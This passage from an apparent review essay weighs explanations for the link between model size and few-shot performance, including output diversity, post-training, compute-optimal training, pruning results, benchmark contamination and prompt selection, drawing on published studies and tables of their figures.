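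In September 2026, Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compared models with this standard. They took openings of three to five tokens from the training data, with no worked examples, and had models continue them. They then compared these continuations with the ones in the data. The difficulty is that most openings come with only one real continuation. So they measured the variety of the openings and continuations together, then subtracted the variety of the openings:

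$$H(Y \mid X) = H(X,Y) - H(X)$$

Here $X$ is the opening, $Y$ is the continuation and $H$ is entropy, a measure of variety. They calculated entropy from numerical representations of meaning and converted the result into an effective number of different continuations.

In the main experiment, which used models of about 1B parameters, the figure for Pythia's training data was 263. Pythia reached 242 when sampled at its normal probabilities, 232 when the program dropped the least likely tokens, and 176 when it always took the most likely one. OLMo and an older family, GPT-Neo, also had lower figures than their training data under all three methods.

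The gap was still substantial in Pythia 6.9B and in a 7B model from OLMo 3. Larger models can therefore be less varied than their data, but these results don't establish whether the gap grows or shrinks with size. The gap narrowed with more context. When Pythia wrote 64-token continuations, it fell short by an average of 79 after an 8-token opening and 33 after a 32-token one. Few-shot prompts are usually much longer, so the gap may be smaller with them.

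### Post-training and size

Post-training often affects diversity more than size does, so comparing models that differ in both can be misleading. In Shypula and colleagues' experiments, post-training raised the diversity of valid programs by 1.34 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 for size. For stories, it raised the combined score for quality and diversity by 1.50 but lowered diversity alone by 3.60.

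The same thing happened with programs. Among valid programs, models trained on preferences or rewards produced more duplicates than models trained only on example answers. But so many more of their programs were valid that they still produced more distinct valid programs overall. The main results include this check for post-training but not for model size, where it would be just as useful.

Post-training made outputs more like each other but less like the training data. Padmakumar and colleagues found that 41% of the five-token sequences in OLMo 7B's poetry were new, compared with 71% for the post-trained version. They had only one such pair of models to compare, but Davydov and colleagues found a similar increase in SmolLM2. A post-trained model may often answer in a particular way that is rare in its training data, which would explain both changes.

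This makes Zhang and colleagues' results hard to interpret, because every model they tested had been post-trained. The larger models may repeat themselves because of their size, or because post-training affects large models more strongly. The Llama models also came from three releases. The 405B model gave more varied answers than the 70B model, which came from a later release, so differences in training may have mattered more than size in that comparison.

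Base models avoid this problem, but the evidence is limited. In Shypula and colleagues' story experiment, the larger base models scored much higher on quality and diversity combined, but their stories were probably more alike when quality was left out. That result rests on only six comparisons, from two pairs of models under three prompts. In the BARE experiment, which gave base models three examples, the 70B model's outputs were usually better than the 8B model's and about equally varied. So increasing a base model's size probably makes more of its outputs usable but has little effect on how varied they are.

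### What a rise would imply about generalisation

The table lists what each study measured and what happened as models got larger. Less overlap with the training data counts as more novelty.

| Study | What is counted | Do invalid outputs count? | Worked examples in the prompt | Direction with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shypula and colleagues | Valid outputs with different meanings | No for programs; at a low weight for stories | None or two | Up |
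| Zhang and colleagues, different answers | Answers that differ in a useful way | Yes | None | Mostly down |
| Zhang and colleagues, utility | Different answers, weighted by quality | At a low weight | None | Down in Gemma 2, mixed in Llama 3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Different answers in a set of 50, weighted by quality | At a low weight | None mentioned | Best models were not the largest |
| Merrill and colleagues | Length of exact matches with training data | Yes | None | Novelty down |
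| Davydov and colleagues | Distance in meaning from training data | Mostly no | Not stated | Novelty down in SmolLM2, unclear in SmolLM |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | New word sequences, combined with quality | At a low weight | Five for base models | Mostly up |
| Wu and Farnia | Variety of continuations, compared with training data | Yes | None | Below the training data at 1B and 7B |

If larger models produce more valid outputs with different meanings, this may only be because they make fewer mistakes. Even if every model produced the same number of valid outputs, they could all be familiar programs, because the programs in this experiment only had to accept the input. Variety would be stronger evidence of generalisation if the outputs had to follow an unfamiliar rule shown only in the prompt's examples, as in the bit-string tests from *Language Model Crossover*.

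A model could give more different answers to everyday requests because it recalls more of them. Naming ten different African capitals in ten tries shows that it knows ten capitals and doesn't always pick the same one. The number of different jokes or stories could also rise because the model was trained on more of them, and ruling this out would require checking its answers against the training data.

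Less overlap with the training data would rule out the simplest kind of copying, but a model can produce new text with a familiar method, as when it adds two numbers it hasn't seen together. More overlap can also be correct, since a software licence should match the original word for word. When one score combines originality and quality, an increase can come from either. In the OLMo models it came mostly from quality, which suggests that the larger model was better at the task but not that its output was less similar to its training data.

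If larger models came closer to the variety of their training data, they would have captured more of what people write. This could show generalisation, in the modest sense of handling new text of a familiar kind, but only if the openings they were given to continue came from documents they had never seen. Wu and Farnia took their openings from the training data, so a model could match its variety perfectly by memorising every continuation.

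## Other explanations of the size trend: data, training, leaked tests and prompts

A larger model rarely differs from a smaller one only in size. It took more computation to train, and it may also have had different training text or more post-training. Its training text may have included the test questions, or the prompt may happen to suit it better. Any of these could make few-shot accuracy rise with size even if the extra parameters contributed little.

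### More parameters and more computation

All eight GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens, so the amount of text can't explain why the larger ones did better. But training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations, so computation rose in proportion to size, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The 13B model would have needed about 4 trillion tokens to use as much computation as the 175B one.

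Under the formula, increasing the model size $N$ requires either more computation or less training text. The GPT-3 experiment therefore can't show whether the same computation would have been better spent on a smaller model and more text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, studied that choice by training more than 400 models of 70M to 16B parameters on different amounts of text. They fitted the loss with the formula

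$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}$$

where $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, the second term is the cost of having too few parameters, and the third is the cost of too little text. Adding parameters shrinks only the second term. They concluded that developers should increase parameters and text in about equal proportion. By one of their estimates, a 175B model needed 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times what GPT-3 had.

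DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70B parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training its earlier model Gopher, which had 280B parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% with five examples in the prompt and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

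The comparison is imperfect because the two models also differed in their mix of data sources, their tokenizer and the algorithm that adjusted their weights, and there were only two training runs of this size. Chinchilla's larger training set was also more likely to contain test questions, although Hoffmann and colleagues consider this less of a concern for MMLU.

Their results also include scores with and without examples, which show whether the extra text made examples more useful.

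| Test | Examples | Chinchilla, 70B (%) | Gain | Gopher, 280B (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0 → 64 | 16.6 → 35.5 | 18.9 | 10.1 → 28.2 | 18.1 |
| TriviaQA | 0 → 64 | 67.0 → 72.3 | 5.3 | 52.8 → 61.3 | 8.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 → 10 | 43.6 → 66.7 | 23.1 | 29.5 → 43.7 | 14.2 |

Chinchilla was more accurate on all three tests, with or without examples, but it gained clearly more from the examples only on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Training on more text seems to have raised accuracy overall without consistently increasing the benefit from examples.

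Parameter count has since become an even poorer guide to how much training a model received. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, against 20 for Chinchilla. Developers now train some small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheap to run. When a new 8B model beats an old 175B one, the difference may have more to do with training than with size.

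The content of the training text matters as well as the amount. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a 546M-parameter model trained on text that included mathematical reasoning problems did better on such problems than a 1B model trained without them. But among models trained with these problems, accuracy still rose with size, from 546M to 1B to 2.7B.

Training computation is harder to rule out. When Wen and colleagues compared saved copies of models at equal computation, the larger ones were no better at following flipped labels, so computation could account for much of the trend on that kind of task. Researchers could settle this by training a grid of models that varies parameters and tokens separately, then giving every model the same few-shot tests. Hoffmann and colleagues had something close to such a grid but used it to study loss.

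### Instruction tuning against size

Post-training can matter more than a doubling of size. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 open models of 135M to 9B parameters. Each model read a request such as "Set an alarm for 7am" and picked the user's intention from a list. Averaged over eight datasets, the 3B Qwen2.5 model trained to follow instructions scored 0.632, while the 7B Qwen2.5 base model scored 0.600. Instruction tuning raised the score by 0.012 to 0.095 in all six pairs of base and tuned models that allowed a fair comparison.

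The tests were zero-shot, which probably favoured the tuned models. An answer counted only if it matched a label exactly, apart from small differences such as capital letters, so a base model might know the right label but be marked wrong for wording it differently. A few examples would show it the format, so the advantage of tuning could be much smaller in a few-shot test. The models could also write at most 20 tokens, and one model scored zero on one dataset because it used them all on reasoning before it reached an answer.

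Tuning didn't always make up for a weaker base model. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.632, ahead of several tuned 7B models. Among base models, the older BLOOM-7B scored 0.208, slightly below Qwen2.5-0.5B at 0.220, even though BLOOM-7B is about fourteen times as large.

*Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes an OpenAI study in which people preferred the answers of a 1.3B InstructGPT model to those of the 175B GPT-3. They were judging helpfulness, so their preferences are little evidence of how well either model learns from examples.

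If only one of two models has had instruction tuning, the tuning could explain nearly all of a small difference between them. It can't explain the trend among GPT-3's eight sizes or in Pythia, because those are all base models. Experimenters can remove the problem by comparing only base models, or by giving every size in a family the same post-training.

### What shrinking a model removes

Another way to find out what parameters do is pruning, which deletes the less important weights of a trained model. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned OPT and LLaMA models of 13B to 33B parameters and measured how many weights they could delete before average accuracy fell by 5% of its original value.

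| Task | Share of weights they could delete |
|---|---|
| Answering trivia questions from memory | 30% |
| Answering trivia questions with the evidence in the prompt | 50% |
| Giving the prompt's made-up answer instead of the true one | 70% |
| Learning a linear rule from 32 examples | 60% |
| Learning a small decision tree from 32 examples | 70% |

In the last two tasks, each input was four whole numbers between −10 and 10, and a randomly generated rule decided its label. The models couldn't have stored these rules in advance, and they kept most of their ability to learn them after losing more than half their weights.

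OPT models of different sizes, trained on the same amount of text, showed a similar pattern. The 13B model's accuracy at answering trivia from memory was more than 5% lower than the 30B model's. When the prompt contained the evidence, even the 6.7B model stayed within 5% of the 30B model. Jin and colleagues suggest that a model needs storage for every additional fact but could learn many kinds of rule with one fairly small general mechanism.

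However, the 5% limit is more lenient for the rule-learning tasks. A model that scores 70% on a two-way choice can fall to 66.5% and still pass. Guessing would score 50%, so the model has lost 3.5 of the 20 points that show learning, or about a sixth. Guessing almost never gets a trivia answer right, so a 5% drop on trivia is a loss of about a twentieth of the model's ability. This difference exaggerates the contrast but doesn't create all of it, because guessing is just as unlikely to work on questions whose evidence is in the prompt.

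Pruning also starts from a large, trained model. If that model still works with 60% of its weights removed, the remaining weights are enough to run the ability, but a model that was small from the start might not have learned it. The OPT comparison avoids this objection but covers only a narrow range of sizes. Pan and colleagues tested OPT models as small as 350M parameters and found that larger ones were much better at learning arbitrary labels. Much of that improvement may occur below 6.7B.

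Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021) found a similar split with fine-tuning in *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*. They trained T5 models of 77M to 3B parameters on 32 to 2,048 examples of a task. On TriviaQA, the score roughly doubled from 250M to 800M parameters and again from 800M to 3B, but using 64 times as many examples changed it by less than two points. On most other kinds of task, extra examples helped a lot, and the 800M model with four times the data was usually competitive with the 3B model.

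They then removed the options from multiple-choice questions but otherwise left the questions the same. Now extra examples hardly helped, but extra parameters did. To name the capital of Micronesia without options, a model must have stored the fact that it is Palikir. If the options are Rome, Tokyo, Yaren and Palikir, the model can rule out the two famous cities and guess between the others, and it can learn that strategy from examples.

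Stored knowledge could therefore explain most of the size trend on factual tests, which make up a good part of the GPT-3 benchmarks. It does not explain well why GPT-3 beat the 13B model by 40 points at removing symbols inserted into common English words, since those words surely appeared many times in both models' training data. Testing every model in a family on the same questions, with and without the necessary facts in the prompt, would show how much of the trend on each test comes from stored knowledge.

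### Test questions in GPT-3's training data

A model can also score well because it saw the test during training. Brown and colleagues tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much, so they measured the effect afterwards. They flagged any test item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, or that appeared there in full if it was shorter than 13 words. Then they compared GPT-3's score on the remaining "clean" items with its score on the full test. A lower clean score would suggest that leaks had inflated the result.

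In a quarter of the benchmarks, the method flagged more than half of the items, but most scores barely changed. Six groups of tests needed a closer look:

- **Reading comprehension.** The method flagged over 90% of the items in three tests. In every case the researchers checked, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers.
- **German-to-English translation.** The matches were single-language snippets, mostly about news events, with no translation attached.
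- **Reversed words and anagrams.** Many matches were trivial, such as "kayak = kayak". Removing them made the test harder, which looked like evidence of a leak.
- **PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.** The method flagged 29% of the items, and the clean score was 3 points lower.
- **Winograd, a test of what pronouns refer to.** It flagged 45%, and the clean score was 2.6% lower. The training data really did contain 132 of the problems.
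- **Predicting ordinary text.** The training data contained almost all of several standard test sets, so the researchers didn't report those results.

On PIQA, a model 25 times smaller than GPT-3 showed a similar drop. If GPT-3 had memorised the flagged items, the smaller model should have gained much less from them, so the researchers suspect that these items were easier. On the other tests too, the differences were about the same in small models as in large ones.

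"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports a search of GPT-3's training data for the three-digit arithmetic problems in its test. The search found 17 of the 2,000 additions, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Even if GPT-3 had memorised all 17 additions, they would add less than one point to its three-digit addition score of about 80%.

The 13-word method looks for exact matches, so it misses paraphrases and translations. Leaks have also become more serious since 2020. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that some recent base models can reproduce whole benchmark questions and their reference answers when neither is in the prompt. This matters here because researchers prefer base models for studying few-shot prompting.

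### Whether larger models gain more from leaks

Leaks would distort the size trend only if they helped some sizes more than others. They probably help larger models more, because a model has to get every token right to recite a memorised solution. Suppose a solution is 200 tokens long, and a small model gives each correct token a probability of 0.98 while a large one gives it 0.999. Sampled at a temperature of 1, the small model would recite the whole solution 2% of the time ($0.98^{200}$), and the large one 82% of the time.

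In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a leaked test by deliberately training models of 34M to 344M parameters on text that included up to 3,162 copies of the MATH competition test. Up to about ten copies made little difference to accuracy, but accuracy jumped at around 100 copies.

Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, even though they were trained on more text in total. By the paper's figures, 100 copies made up about a fifth of the smallest model's training data but only 2% of the largest model's.

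Rewording the problems or changing the numbers brought accuracy back to almost zero at every size. The models had memorised the text and learned no usable mathematics from it. These models were too small to solve such problems anyway, so the experiment can't show whether a capable model would learn something more general from leaked problems.

Two other results suggest the effect could be weaker in practice. Training for longer on fresh text reduced the leak's effect, and the larger models lost their advantage more readily. Raising the temperature to 1 cut the accuracy of some heavily contaminated models by a factor of 40, while models with little contamination lost about half of theirs. A higher temperature is therefore an easy test for a suspected leak, since memorised answers seem more fragile than worked-out ones.

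In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) used much larger models and a different kind of leak. Each task came with a code and four possible values, and only a private list showed which value was correct. A model that hadn't seen the list could only guess, with a 25% chance of being right. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on a different half of the list, and compared them on the same tasks.

| Type of task | Gain from the leak, Mistral 7B (points) | Gain from the leak, Gemma 4 31B (points) |
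|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 3.2 | 10.7 |
| Short Python programs | 7.2 | 4.3 |

The larger model gained more on one type of task and less on the other. This is weak evidence about size either way, because the models came from different developers and Singh ran them with different settings. But the gains survived when Singh reworded the tasks, which seems to contradict Schaeffer and colleagues. The results probably differ because different kinds of material leaked. Rewording a test detects only some leaks, because a model that has memorised a fact, such as which value goes with which code, can still answer the reworded question, whereas a memorised passage no longer helps.

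### Fresh and altered tests

If leaked test questions explain why larger models do better, they should lose more accuracy when the questions are new. On mathematics, recent studies mostly find that accuracy falls for all the models tested. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), every model did worse on GSM1k, a newly written set of school problems, than on GSM8K, the well-known set it imitates. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports lower scores on altered GSM8K problems for all 14 model set-ups it tested. The average drop was 1.2% for paraphrased problems and 4.0% for problems whose meaning had changed.

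In results for individual models, the smaller models' scores tend to fall more when problems are altered. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) compares original and altered problems in Bangla. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B lost 39.9 points and Qwen3-32B lost 28.6. The two GPT-OSS models (20B and 120B) lost least. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on problems with irrelevant material added, and only GPT-4o mini, a small, low-cost model, collapsed.

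We would see the opposite if memorised answers produced the larger models' lead. The result isn't conclusive, because an altered problem is often harder as well as new. Some versions add a step, for example, which a weak model will struggle with whether or not it memorised the original. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step cut its loss to 12.7 points, so memorisation was probably not its main problem.

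Results in forecasting are very different. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared leading cloud models with models that run on a local computer. The cloud models led by 35.8% on the full set of questions, but by only 8.9% on events that took place after the models' training data ended. About three-quarters of their apparent advantage disappeared when they couldn't already know the outcome.

Cloud models differ from local ones in more than size, and knowing the news isn't quite the same as having seen the test. But the contrast with mathematics fits the evidence from shrinking models. Extra parameters especially help models store facts, so a leaked test probably helps larger models most when the answer is a single fact, and less when each problem needs its own calculation.

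Leaks could therefore explain most of a strong model's lead on some tests and almost none of it on others. They are least likely to explain results on randomly generated rules, such as the bitstring tasks, because there was no fixed set of answers to leak. For ordinary benchmarks, the best control is to give every model in a family a new test, written after training ended and as difficult as the old one. To check that the two tests are equally difficult, experimenters could give both to an older model trained before either existed, which should score about the same on each.

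### The choice of prompt

Rewording a prompt slightly can change accuracy as much as a large change in model size. EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, describes an experiment in which researchers tried many few-shot prompts for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, hoping to find that larger models work with a wider variety of prompts. In the table, Ada, Babbage and Curie are versions of GPT-3 from smallest to largest, and the spread is the standard deviation across prompts.

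| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 51.9 | 3.7 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 69.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 67.4 | 8.1 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 63.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 56.5 | 6.8 |

Accuracy didn't rise steadily with size. Babbage beat Curie, and the smaller GPT-Neo model beat the larger one. More accurate models were generally also more sensitive to the prompt, the opposite of what the researchers had hoped. The prompts that worked best differed almost entirely from model to model.

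That lack of agreement is a problem for any experiment that uses one prompt for every size. If the researchers pick the wording that works best for their largest model, it may not suit the smaller ones, and the size trend will look steeper than it should.

Even choosing the best prompt separately for each model can exaggerate the trend. If accuracy across prompts follows a bell curve, the best of 12 prompts typically scores about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. Reporting only that best result would add about 6 points to Ada's score and 14 to Babbage's, widening the gap between them from 17.5 points to about 25 without either model improving.

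Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) point out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that choosing a prompt this way also isn't really few-shot. An experimenter who gives the model five examples but uses hundreds of other labelled questions to pick the wording has used far more than five. Brown and colleagues did something similar when they chose the number of examples for some tests.

To see how much this matters, Perez and colleagues tested nine models with 82M to 175B parameters on factual questions, such as where Dante was born. They used five examples and about 12 candidate prompts for each kind of fact. In one condition, they used extra labelled questions to choose the prompt. In another, they used only the five examples. They put four in the prompt, measured the probability the model gave to the answer of the fifth, repeated this with each example left out in turn, and chose the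 prompt that did best.

Prompts chosen with the extra labels scored 5 to 7 points higher on average than prompts chosen from the five examples alone. They often let a model beat a larger one whose prompt had been chosen without the extra labels, so those labels could improve performance as much as a step up in size. With the 175B model, choosing from the five examples alone found the best prompt only 21% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. About one time in twenty, it led to a prompt that did 40% worse than average. Bad choices like these hurt performance more in the larger models.

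An overstatement of 5 to 7 points at every size would leave the slope of the trend unchanged. Prompt choice could account for the whole difference between neighbouring sizes, such as Babbage and Curie, and could turn a flat trend into a slight rise. Its effect is much too small to explain a 40-point lead like GPT-3's on symbol removal, unless the prompt suited the smaller models unusually badly. Experimenters can guard against this effect by choosing a varied set of prompts before seeing any results, testing every model size with all of them, and reporting the average and the spread.
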